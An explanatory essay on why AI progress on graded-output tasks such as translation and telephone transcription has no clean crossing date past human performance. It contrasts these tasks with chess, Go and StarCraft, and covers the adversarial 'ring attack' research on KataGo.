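# Why AI tasks with graded output quality lack a clear moment of surpassing humans

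## What does it mean to say that a machine has surpassed people at a task?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) commonly measure progress by comparing machines with people. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) lists areas as different as language understanding, the board game Go and the video game StarCraft where human performance has often been the main yardstick. Some of these comparisons have a clear result. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match, and anyone who knew the rules could check who had won. Translations are harder to compare. If a human translator and a program each translate a German news article into English, one competent reader of both languages might prefer the human version because it keeps a qualification that the program dropped, while another might prefer the program's version because it reads more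 naturally. Neither reader is mistaken, and no set of rules determines which version is better.

Translation has *graded output*, meaning work whose quality varies by degrees and has to be scored, either with a metric or by judgement. A transcript of a telephone call is also graded output, because it can contain two wrong words or twenty. The *human range* is the span of performance from a beginner to the best living person. In chess it runs from around 800 to 2882 on the Elo scale of playing strength, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI progress. *Traversal* is a machine's progress through that range from bottom to top. Computer chess had probably begun its traversal by 1957, when a program already played about as well as a beginner. A *crossing date* is the date on which machine performance first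 reaches a stated human level. One task can have several crossing dates; chess programs, for example, overtook club players well before they overtook champions.

Finding a crossing date requires measuring people as well as machines. A *human baseline* is the measured performance of particular people working under particular conditions. SuperGLUE is a well-known set of English language tests, and for six of its ten tasks the human baseline was the majority answer of five paid online workers on 100 questions, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023; NLU means natural-language understanding). Scoring often needs a *reference*, a human transcript or translation that the scorer treats as the correct answer. If the reference has "car" and the program wrote "automobile", a simple metric counts an error. Scoring may also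 need *raters*, people who score or compare outputs, like the two readers of the German article.

*Human parity* is the claim that a machine's output is as good as that of a stated group of people, and each study defines it in its own way. Microsoft's *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) gives two definitions. Under the first, a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent in quality to a human one. Under the second, which the paper uses, a machine reaches parity if the quality scores of its translations and the human translations show no statistically significant difference over a whole test set.

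### Five open choices

The sentence "machines have surpassed people at translation" doesn't specify which people, on which material, by which metric, in whose judgement, or by what margin. "Machines have surpassed people at chess" doesn't either, but the game and its institutions settle nearly all of these questions.

| What the claim leaves open | A chess match | A news translation |
|---|---|---|
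| Which people? | The champion, whom earlier results have already identified | A bilingual amateur, a hired professional, or the best translator anyone can find |
| On which material? | The standard starting position | Any articles, in any language pair, with or without the surrounding text |
| By which metric? | Wins, draws and losses | Overlap with a reference, a rating for accuracy or fluency, or a count of errors |
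| In whose judgement? | Nobody's, because checkmate follows from the rules | Ordinary readers, bilingual amateurs or professional translators |
| With what margin? | More points than the opponent over an agreed number of games | A higher average score, or merely no detectable difference |

A short chess match can leave a little doubt about who is better, because the weaker player sometimes wins. AI Impacts therefore does not treat Deep Blue's victory as proof that the machine was the better player overall. Translation has this problem and four others.

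From the evidence, I think the choice of people to compare the machine with matters most, because changing that choice alone can reverse the verdict.

 

In 2019, the competition organisers at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) had two human translations of the same German texts. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) compared the machine output with both and found that the claim of parity held against the worse translation but not the better one, so a study that used only the worse translation would have reported parity.

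Researchers differ widely in whom they choose to represent human performance. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, recruited 24 people with research experience in the relevant fields and paid each of them to study for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted every task, and the best attempt became the baseline. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind proposal for measuring artificial general intelligence, would instead compare systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school. Some baselines are set without measuring anyone. In its chart of human and machine scores, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets the human figure for household chores at 100% because people do such chores routinely. All three kinds of baseline can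 be labelled "human", and the same machine could surpass one and fall short of another.

A human baseline also depends on the conditions people worked under. SuperGLUE combined human baselines from separate studies, and the workers on one of its reading tasks earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on several others earned $23.75. Declerck and colleagues suspect that the low pay explains part of the machines' large lead on that reading task. This is reasonable, but they did not rerun the task at higher pay.

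The test material is less conspicuous and easier to get wrong. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people answered a small sample of the questions while the machines answered all of them; in the worst case, the human sample was 3% of the test. For translation, *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), a re-examination of Microsoft's claim, raises the questions of which language the source text was originally written in and how much of the surrounding article the raters could see. The question of original language doesn't arise in chess.

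Simple automatic metrics compare the output with a reference. Word error rate, used for transcription, counts wrong words. BLEU, used for translation, counts the short runs of words that an output shares with the reference, but a system can score higher than another on BLEU without human judges preferring it. If people do the scoring instead, someone has to decide whose judgement counts. Most users of machine translation are not translators, so *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity* asks whether parity should count if ordinary users see no significant difference, even when an experienced professional does. The answer depends on what the translation is for, so no experiment can settle it. Raters may also disagree for reasons other than carelessness. Declerck and colleagues point to questions with several plausible answers and to real differences in perspective.

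The margin has to be tested statistically. Under Microsoft's definition, a machine reaches parity if the test detects no significant difference between it and people, and the paper adds that this doesn't mean the machine *outperforms* them. A small or noisy test often misses a difference that a larger one would find, so a weaker study makes it easier to claim parity in this sense but harder to establish that a machine has *surpassed* people.

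The forum essay *superhuman isn't well specified* adds effort to the list, and illustrates it with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. OpenAI's o3, a leading model when the essay appeared, scored 87.5%, against roughly 64% for the average online worker, but it cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person. Whether that counts as surpassing people depends on whether the claim includes a budget. Chess also partly addresses this with a clock, which limits both sides' thinking time but not the energy they use.

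### Three claims under one name

"Human-level" or "superhuman" performance can mean that a machine matches a typical person, matches a professional, or exceeds the best person. For specialised skills, these standards are very far apart. Most people cannot translate Chinese at all, so a program that produces barely usable translations already beats the typical person, even though it is far from mastering the task.

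*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by how their performance compares with people's. The lowest level for AI is performance equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person's. The next levels are the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of *skilled* adults, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The highest level is for systems that outperform every human. The paper places Deep Blue at the 99th-percentile level and the later chess program Stockfish at the highest. It describes these placements as approximate, but they show that even beating a world champion need not mean that a system outperforms every human.

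Outside games, the strongest claim, that a machine has surpassed the best person, is also the hardest to test. The forum essay discusses CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia that did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Since fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, it had plainly passed the typical person, and there was a decent case that it matched professionals. But a comparison with four radiologists provides almost no evidence about whether it surpassed the best one in the world. Burnell and colleagues face the same problem when they consider requiring a system to reach the highest score in the human sample, and they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Adding people to the sample can only raise the maximum or leave it unchanged. Chess avoids this problem because players regularly compete in tournaments to determine who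 is best, while translation has no comparable ranking.

Forecasts also mix levels of human performance. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers about when AI would reach a series of milestones. The translation milestone was to do about as well as a person fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. For transcribing speech in a noisy room, the standard was a typical human; for folding laundry, the median clothing-store employee; for Go, the best players in the world, with the machine limited to as many training games as they had played. The median forecasts were 8 years for translation and 17.6 years for Go. Because the translation milestone required only an amateur's level and the Go milestone required a champion's with limited training, the longer forecast for Go doesn't show that the researchers thought it was the harder task.

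### Why anyone wants the dates

Much of the interest in crossing dates comes from wanting to know how long AI will take to get from the level of an ordinary person to that of an Einstein. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, looked for evidence in tasks that machines had already learned. Chess programs had spent about four decades beating better and better players, and backgammon programs about two. Grace argued that if narrow systems usually cross the human range slowly, general AI may also take some time to progress from the least skilled work to AI research, though she allowed that general systems might behave differently. Researchers still dispute how quickly AI crosses the human range.

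AI Impacts later collected such crossing times. AI Impacts (2020) gives around 50 years for chess and over 30 for Go, both from beginner to superhuman; about 20 for StarCraft, from beginner to high professional; and 3 for classifying ImageNet images, from an untrained person's level to a trained person's. The endpoints differ between tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. The group's index page, *Range of human performance*, links to crossing times for chess, Go, English draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, but not for translation or transcription. Grace's essay mentions machine translation as something that seemed to be moving gradually through the range of human expertise, but gives no number of years.

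*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project, tried to answer AI Impacts' question for five kinds of task but only partly succeeded. For some tasks, researchers had tested programs only against experts, so the programs could not be compared with beginners or average people. For others, human and machine work differed more in kind than in degree. The project did find a clear figure for one form of poker, in which programs took 18 years to go from above-average to superhuman play. It found no such figure for text summarization, and its table has no row for superhuman summaries. The table shows programs going from beginner to average between 2005 and 2019, but the beginner-level programs of 2005 copied out important sentences and the average-level programs of 2019 wrote new ones, so the task itself had changed.

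## Why can chess and Go be given a date?

Chess programs did the same task in 1957 and 2006, whereas text summarizers did not do the same task in 2005 and 2019. Chess has fixed rules and a recognised champion, and it also allows a direct comparison between a program and a person. Match organisers can test whether a program is stronger than a given grandmaster (a holder of the highest title in chess) by having the two play each other. The two sides can play as many games as both are willing to, which matters because one game is weak evidence about who is better.

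### What a rating lead is worth

Elo ratings predict results. If player A has the rating Ra and player B has the rating Rb, then A's expected score in a game between them is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Suppose A leads by 100 points. The exponent is −0.25, 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, and E is 1/1.56, or 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. Only the difference enters the formula, so 100 points mean the same thing between two beginners as between two champions.

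Ratings also predict the results of players who have never met. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C, then A should score 76% against C. This assumes that differences in strength add up, an assumption that fails badly in one case from Go.

Luck can easily affect who wins a short match, even when one player has a 100-point lead. The table below gives the chances of winning with such a lead, assuming for simplicity that no game ends in a draw.

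| Games in the match | Stronger player wins | Tie | Weaker player wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | – | 36% |
| 6 | 63% | 24% | 13% |
| 24 | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The stronger player's expected margin grows in proportion to the number of games, while the typical effect of luck grows only with its square root. Over *n* games, the stronger player scores 0.64*n* on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48√*n*. In six games that is 3.8 points, give or take 1.2, so a 3–3 tie would not be surprising. In a hundred games it is 64 points, give or take 4.8, which puts a 50–50 tie almost three standard deviations below the average. Draws reduce the variation in the total, so a long match with draws is at least as decisive.

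A smaller lead takes more games to detect. With a lead of 20 points, the stronger player has about a 96% chance of winning a match of 1,000 games. Two programs can play that many games, but a world champion won't. This causes most of the uncertainty about when chess programs surpassed humans.

### Deep Blue and the years after it

Chess can be given an exact date, 11 May 1997, when Deep Blue won a match against Kasparov 3½–2½. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history, this was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Kasparov had won their first match 4–2 in February 1996, and Deep Blue was improved before the second.

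Whether Deep Blue was the stronger player is harder to establish. Three of the six games were draws. If two equal players draw half their games on average, each has a 39% chance of winning a six-game match by at least 3½–2½. The score alone is therefore weak evidence that Deep Blue was stronger.

Soon after the match, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat concluded in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* that the machine had not yet shown itself better than the best human player. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances. In the second game he resigned when he could have forced a draw, which would have tied the match 3–3. In the sixth he made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move and resigned after nineteen. They also pointed out that IBM had paid for the right to play the champion, while a human challenger would have had to beat other leading grandmasters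 first. One of those grandmasters, such as the former champion Anatoly Karpov, might have had a style that was harder for the machine to play against.

More games could have resolved these problems. Kasparov asked for ten, on neutral ground and with access beforehand to records of the machine's play. IBM declined and retired Deep Blue, so the question had to be tested with other programs, most of which ran on ordinary commercial computers.

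| Date | Machine and opponent | Score, machine first |
|---|---|---|
| October 2002 | Deep Fritz v. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion | 4–4 |
| January 2003 | Deep Junior v. Kasparov | 3–3 |
| November 2003 | X3D Fritz v. Kasparov | 2–2 |
| October 2004 | Three programs v. Ponomariov, Topalov and Karjakin | 8½–3½ |
| 2005 | Hydra v. Michael Adams, ranked seventh in the world | 5½–½ |
| November 2005 | Three programs v. three former world champions | 8–4 |
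| November–December 2006 | Deep Fritz v. Kramnik, world champion | 4–2 |

In 2002 and 2003, chess programs scored half the points, 9 out of 18. From 2004 to 2006 they scored 26 out of 36, or 72%, which corresponds to a lead of about 166 Elo points. Equal players who drew half their games would produce a score that lopsided less than once in a thousand tries. The totals mix several programs and opponents of unequal strength, and only one of the later opponents was the reigning undisputed champion, but they are still much better evidence than six games in New York.

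The conditions varied too, mostly in the human players' favour. *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)* (Friedel, 2022) describes the 2002 match between Kramnik and Fritz as hard-fought. Kramnik had a copy of Fritz to practise against for several months before the match. He could also adjourn very long games overnight and analyse the position with the program's help. Kasparov had no such help in 1997. Kramnik's 4–4 result may therefore understate Fritz's strength.

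In 2006 Kramnik again received a copy of the program in advance, but this time he lost 4–2, according to FIDE's *World Chess Champion Vladimir Kramnik vs. Deep Fritz* (2006). He had overlooked a checkmate in one move in the second game. Fox News reported that he told reporters he still had a chance with more time to prepare. But the Washington Times (2006) wrote in its chess column that week that humanity had already accepted the machines' clear edge. Müller (2020), in *Historical riddle*, calls the match the last big one between a person and a machine, and notes that Kramnik did not win a game. The last known human win against a top program under normal tournament conditions was Ruslan Ponomariov's against Fritz in November 2005.

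Ratings, like the matches, indicate that computers surpassed humans at chess in the mid-2000s. AI Impacts dates the crossing to 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list. The highest human rating at the time was Kasparov's 2851. Under the Elo formula, a 51-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 57%. A forum post, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, uses the same list but puts the crossing in 2005, when the program Shredder 9 was on top. Both dates are approximate, because computers and people are rated on separate lists whose points are only roughly comparable.

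The start of the traversal is less certain. The 1957 program's beginner-level rating comes from an unsourced chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Another unsourced chart puts some machine above 1000 around 1950. Starting in 1950 would lengthen AI Impacts' estimate from about 49 years to 56, while keeping the 1957 start and ending with Deep Blue's match would shorten it to 40.

### AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and won 4–1, losing only the fourth game. In May 2017 a later version beat Ke Jie of China, then the top-ranked player in the world, 3–0.

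These matches were also short. Between equal players, each has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, and a 12.5% chance of winning three out of three. So Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, doesn't treat the Ke Jie match as proof and adds a second piece of evidence. In October 2017 DeepMind presented a new version that had beaten the May version, which played Ke Jie, in 89 of 100 games. By the Elo formula, that is a lead of about 360 points. If the May version would be expected to win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should therefore win more than half. Since the May version had just won three out of three, 11% is a very low threshold, and Grace settles on 2017.

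The argument depends on differences in strength adding up across pairs of players, but a later result supports the conclusion more directly. ELF OpenGo, an openly available program modelled on DeepMind's, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. If the two sides were equally strong, the program would win all 20 about once in a million tries. A cautious reader could date the crossing to those games, which is only a year or two after Grace's date.

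Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human skill, starting some time before 1987. That date again comes from informed guesses, including those of David Fotland, who wrote a successful early Go program, because programs at that time tended not to enter human tournaments and so had no ratings. The rules of Go were as clear in 1987 as they were in 2017, but producing a date also required somebody to organise the games.

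### StarCraft and the conditions of play

Even when a game has clear winners, people can disagree about who is better. StarCraft II players gather resources, build bases and command armies all at once, without taking turns. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat a professional known as TLO, who was not playing his usual faction, in five games out of five. It then won five out of five against a stronger professional, MaNa. People began disputing whether AlphaStar was the better player as soon as DeepMind published the games.

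Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the complaints. A person watches a screen and works a mouse and keyboard, whereas AlphaStar received a list of units with their properties and sent its commands straight to the game, so it could not misclick. In most games it also had access to the whole map at once, except for what the game hides from every player, while a person has to move a camera around. DeepMind had limited how many actions the program could take, and the totals looked fair. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute to his 270, and in their fastest five seconds the rates were 495 and 615 actions per minute, respectively.

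But MaNa's fastest bursts came early in the game, when he was switching between his workers and his main building to little effect, while AlphaStar's came in battle, where every action mattered. Korzekwa reviewed 15 games between professionals and found that their peak rates in combat were usually around 200 to 350 actions per minute. After discounting empty clicks, he could not confidently identify anyone exceeding 400 to 450. AlphaStar's peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that speed had substantially influenced the result, though he thought the question was harder than many of DeepMind's critics claimed.

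In January 2019 MaNa played a version that had to move a camera, and won by exploiting a glaring flaw in how it managed its units. Even this result is hard to interpret, because the new version also had only half as much training as the agents that had beaten him.

DeepMind later restricted the program further. By October 2019, it had to use a camera and had a built-in reaction time (ZME Science, 2019). DeepMind said the program could by then defeat 99.8% of human players (Fortune, 2019). That leaves one player in 500, presumably including the best professionals. Korzekwa (2020) dates StarCraft's traversal from 1998 to 2018. He labels the endpoint "superhuman" in his table, but in the text he claims only that AlphaStar had reached a broadly high professional level. He adds that the comparison depends on how fast the program may give commands.

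So StarCraft has a date for when AI beat a strong professional, but on this evidence it has no firm date for when AI passed the best player under conditions both sides accept as fair. Chess and Go mostly avoid this problem. Both players can see the whole board, and moving a piece takes no skill, so a machine gains nothing from more precise physical control.

### People who beat superhuman Go programs

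A result from Go makes it harder to set a clean date for when programs surpassed people. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone could download. Their program could query KataGo's neural network without limit to learn how KataGo would respond, but it could not see inside the network. During a game it could only place stones or pass. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings that make KataGo much stronger than any person, and training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

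The attacking program won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, which KataGo failed to rescue in time. More thinking time helped KataGo only somewhat, and it still lost 72% of the games when it searched ten million positions per move. Amateurs easily beat the attacking program, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no set of Elo ratings could describe all of them at once.

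Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer's help to consistently beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs, so it is hard to dismiss as a laboratory curiosity. These wins matter because skill at a game is judged by winning.

KataGo's developer began adding examples of the ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the newer networks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found that they withstood the original attack but still lost to new ones. One new attack used a different method, in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of its games against the strongest network of late 2023, but was less effective when KataGo searched more deeply. A new version of the ring attack won 56% of its games against a network from May 2024, even with KataGo searching 65,536 positions per move,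 far above the 64 that the researchers set as the threshold for superhuman play.

They also tried two defences of their own. In one, an attacker and a defender trained against each other for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all but the last of the attackers, but a new attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search depth. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and ring attacks beat that too. They suspect the training method is responsible, because a program that learns by playing itself may never meet an opponent who would try something so odd. As of those 2024 tests, the weakness had not been fixed.

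Whether the ring attack undermines the date of 2017 depends on which human level the date refers to. If it marks when a program first played better than the best professional playing ordinary Go, the attack changes very little, because Ke Jie lost, and so did the four professionals who faced ELF OpenGo. But if it marks when a program became too strong for any person, including one who has studied its weaknesses, it is doubtful that the Go programs in these tests had reached that level. AlphaGo might well have been vulnerable in 2017. Wang and colleagues cite separate work in which an attacker beat a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, in 65% of games at a setting they estimate to be at least as strong as a top-200 professional.

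Preparation of this kind is fair and has precedent. Kasparov won in 1996 partly by finding Deep Blue's weaknesses during the match. Ten years later, Kramnik had a copy of Fritz to study and still could not win a game. This is some evidence that chess programs also meet the stricter standard, though a few weeks of practice by one grandmaster is a much milder test than an attacker trained on the program's own responses.

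### How wide is the interval?

In chess, the defensible dates for passing the best human player run from 1997 to 2006. The date is 1997 if the first match victory over a champion is enough, and between 2004 and 2006 if a convincing record is required. In Go, the range for ordinary play is 2016 to 2017, or slightly later if a longer run of games is required, while the date for beating every prepared opponent is still open. The nine-year range of dates in chess is short compared with the 49 years that programs took to cross the human range, and a narrow range of dates doesn't mean that progress was fast.

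The interval stays narrow because chess players can measure their disagreements in Elo points. On AI Impacts' figures, the best programs gained about 43 points a year on average between 1957 and 2006. If two people differ by 100 points over how strong a program was, or how strong it had to be, their dates will differ by a little over two years. That gap would vary somewhat because progress was not perfectly even, but it can't stretch to decades. Differences in translation quality can't be converted into years this way, and even a rating based on readers' preferences would depend on whose preferences it used.

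Continued progress also made the exact threshold less important. By July 2020 the best chess program on the Swedish list was rated 3558, while the highest human rating ever recorded was 2882. If the two lists are comparable, the program's expected score against a human with that rating is 98%. It would still be far ahead if the lists were misaligned by 200 points, or if the best human player were much stronger than anyone on record. Sceptics had good reasons to reject Deep Blue's victory in 1997, but within a decade those reasons no longer affected the conclusion that machines had surpassed humans at chess.

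## When did machines match people at transcribing telephone calls?

If any task with graded output has a clear date when machines surpassed people, transcribing telephone calls should, because transcripts can be scored on a common scale. Since 2000, researchers have tested one system after another on the same recorded calls, and in 2016 and 2017 two companies also paid people to transcribe them.

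### How the scoring works

Word error rate (WER) is the number of errors in a transcript divided by the number of words in the reference. Scoring software lines up the transcript with the reference so that the two differ in as few places as possible. It then counts the words that the transcriber substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). If the reference has N words, then

WER = (S + D + I)/N

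Suppose the reference is "well I was going to call them on Sunday night" and a program writes "well I is going to call on Sunday at night". The program has substituted "is" for "was", deleted "them" and inserted "at". That makes three errors against ten reference words, or a WER of 30%. Every error counts equally, regardless of its effect on the meaning. A program that inserts enough extra words can score above 100%.

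The best-known test calls come from an evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in 2000. In the Switchboard part, pairs of strangers discuss an assigned topic. In the CallHome part, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Each part has 40 speakers and a little over 21,000 words, and together they last 3.7 hours. CallHome is harder for both people and machines, because the callers speak more casually and mention things outsiders don't know about.

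For a long time machines transcribed telephone calls very poorly. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives an error rate of 43% for a strong system on Switchboard calls in 1995, five years before the NIST test, and 19.3% for Cambridge University's system in 2000. IBM's system had reached 8.0% by May 2015. *The Microsoft 2016 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, September 2016) reported 6.2%.

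### Microsoft's claim

A month later the same Microsoft team announced that its system had caught up with people. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016, revised February 2017) reported error rates for the system of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers.

The team got the human figures through Microsoft's existing arrangement with a large transcription vendor. Every week the vendor received dozens of hours of audio. One person transcribed it from scratch, and a second listened and corrected the errors. One week, the researchers added the NIST calls to the audio without telling the transcribers. The transcribers heard the same short segments as the machine, usually a sentence or a fragment from one side of a call. Separating the speakers made the work easier, but it also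 hid what the other person had just said.

The researchers then adjusted the human transcripts, partly by trial and error, to remove differences in spelling and formatting from the reference. Two of them, Stolcke and Droppo (2017), later called this effectively "cheating" in the transcribers' favour in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. They also explained that the team wanted a benchmark for ordinary commercial work rather than the most accurate human transcript possible.

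This design measures ordinary work well, because the transcribers didn't know they were being compared with a machine and they worked from the same audio. But the results don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that the system edged past the human benchmark. The difference of 0.1 percentage points on Switchboard's 21,400 words is about 21 words, and the 0.3-point difference on CallHome is about 65 words. As a rough guide, if every error were independent, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two such transcripts by about 50 words on Switchboard and 70 on CallHome. Stolcke and Droppo applied three standard statistical tests and found no significant difference between the machine's errors and the transcribers'.

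A single kind of error could make a difference as large as the machine's 21-word lead. On Switchboard, the system wrote an acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" 29 times where the caller had only hesitated ("uh"), while the transcribers did so four times. If the scoring rules had not counted this confusion as an error, the machine's lead would have more than doubled.

So Microsoft found no difference between its system and professionals doing routine work. This is evidence of parity in a weak sense, but not evidence that the system was better.

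### IBM's reply

IBM's researchers suspected that 5.9% was too high an error rate for people, because the field had long assumed about 4%. They hired the transcription company Appen to measure it again. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, March 2017) reported the results, along with those of a new IBM system. The system's error rates were 5.5% on Switchboard and 10.3% on CallHome, both lower than Microsoft's. But the best human transcriber had error rates of 5.1% and 6.8%, and the researchers concluded that machines had not reached parity.

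IBM therefore had the better machine and made the weaker claim. The table shows how much this depended on the people.

| Transcript | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Appen transcriber 1, before and after checking | 6.1%, 5.6% | 8.7%, 7.8% |
| Appen transcriber 2, before and after checking | 5.3%, 5.1% | 6.9%, 6.8% |
| Appen transcriber 3, before and after checking | 5.7%, 5.2% | 8.0%, 7.6% |
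| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

On Switchboard, IBM's system made fewer errors than transcriber 1, even after a senior colleague had checked that transcriber's work. If IBM had hired only transcriber 1, it would have had to report that the machine was slightly ahead. The machine trailed transcriber 2 by 0.4 points, or about 86 words. That gap is a little under twice the shift that chance would typically produce on the same rough assumption, so the Switchboard result is only modest evidence against parity.

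On CallHome, however, the machine did worse than all three transcribers, whether or not their work had been checked. It trailed the best of them by 3.5 points, or about 750 words, which chance can't plausibly explain. Saon and colleagues called human parity on CallHome "a distant dream".

IBM's researchers also argued that the Switchboard test made machines look better than they were. Of its 40 speakers, 36 also appear in the calls used to train transcription systems, some in as many as eight different conversations, so a system could learn how they talk. Stolcke and Droppo checked this on Microsoft's system, which had an average error rate of 7.5% on the four unfamiliar speakers and 5.9% on the rest. But the human transcribers, who had no such training, showed almost the same gap, 7.7% against 6.0%, so the four speakers seem simply to have been harder to understand. This weakens IBM's argument,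 though four speakers are too few to rule out a small advantage from familiarity.

### Why the two human figures differ

Microsoft and IBM tested human transcribers on the same calls with the same official scoring rules, but their error rates differed by 0.8 points on Switchboard and 4.5 points on CallHome. The studies differed in several ways, all favouring IBM's transcribers.

Appen knew about the experiment and took an active part. It picked transcribers who had done good work on earlier projects and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcript, such as how to write abbreviations and half-finished words. Each transcriber spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of audio, or more than a working week on the whole test. They listened to the calls three or four times, and a checker listened once or twice more. Across the three transcripts, each call was heard 12 to 18 times.

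IBM's researchers told Stolcke and Droppo that Appen's transcribers could also hear entire conversations. This probably mattered most on CallHome. Someone who has listened to a family's call for several minutes is used to the voices and may know who "he" is, while someone who hears only a fragment has to guess or leave a gap. The transcripts are consistent with this. On CallHome, Microsoft's vendor left out "I" 73 times and "and" 59 times, whereas IBM's best transcriber left them out 20 and 18 times. But Xiong and colleagues suggest that pressure to work quickly may explain some of the omissions.

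IBM also used the transcriber who had scored best on the test itself, which lowered its human error rate. The three checked transcripts have an average error rate of 5.3% on Switchboard and 7.4% on CallHome, so choosing the best one accounts for 0.2 of the 0.8 points between the two companies' Switchboard figures and 0.6 of the 4.5 points on CallHome. The rest must come from differences in the people, the briefing, the repeated listening and the context. Neither company varied these one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

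Microsoft's baseline is better for deciding whether to replace a transcription vendor with a machine, while IBM's is better for finding out how well people can understand a telephone call. Neither is the limit of human accuracy, since more transcribers could work on each call, or they could discuss their disagreements. Stolcke and Droppo ask "where to draw the line on human effort", which can't be determined from the recordings.

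### The older human figures

IBM's researchers had expected to confirm the 4% figure, which papers on speech recognition had cited for years, usually from a 1997 review by Richard Lippmann. Xiong and colleagues checked the review and found that it attributed the number to a "personal communication" and gave no data. For nearly two decades, nobody could verify the human level that machines were supposed to reach on this task.

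Better evidence came from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes many of the recordings that speech researchers use. It had several people transcribe calls from NIST's 2003 evaluation and counted how often they disagreed. Very careful transcribers differed on 4.1 to 4.5% of words, and quick ones on 9.6%. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) found that two human transcripts of another set of Switchboard calls differed on about 5% of words. It also cites an earlier project that reported reducing the error rate of the original Switchboard transcripts from roughly 10% to 2% by correcting them.

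These figures are hard to compare with Microsoft's and IBM's to within a few tenths of a point, because they come from other calls. In Microsoft's Switchboard results, the standard deviation between speakers was about 3 points for both the machine and the transcribers, so a different group of 40 speakers could easily have moved either average by half a point. Disagreement between two people also isn't quite the same as error against a reference, although fallible people produced the reference too.

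### The dates

In August 2017 Microsoft reported a new system with an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best human transcriber. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, left CallHome for future work. By then the team accepted that human performance is a range that depends on how much effort people put in.

IBM later lowered the error rates further, to 4.3% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, May 2021). The CallHome rate again exactly matches that of IBM's best transcriber, although IBM had called parity on CallHome a distant dream four years earlier.

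Each human baseline below has its own crossing date, the date when one of these machine results first equaled or beat it.

| Part of the test | Human baseline | Human figure | Machine result | Implied crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard | Quick transcribers' disagreement, on other calls | 9.6% | 8.0% | By May 2015 |
| Switchboard | Microsoft's vendor | 5.9% | 5.8% | October 2016 |
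| Switchboard | IBM's weakest checked transcriber | 5.6% | 5.5% | March 2017 |
| Switchboard | IBM's best checked transcriber | 5.1% | 5.1% | August 2017 |
| Switchboard | Careful transcribers' disagreement, on other calls | 4.1–4.5% | 4.3% | About May 2021 |
| Switchboard | The "personal communication" | 4% | None | Not by early 2022 |
| CallHome | Microsoft's vendor | 11.3% | 11.0% | October 2016 |
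| CallHome | IBM's weakest checked transcriber | 7.8% | 6.8% | Between March 2017 and May 2021 |
| CallHome | IBM's best checked transcriber | 6.8% | 6.8% | May 2021 |

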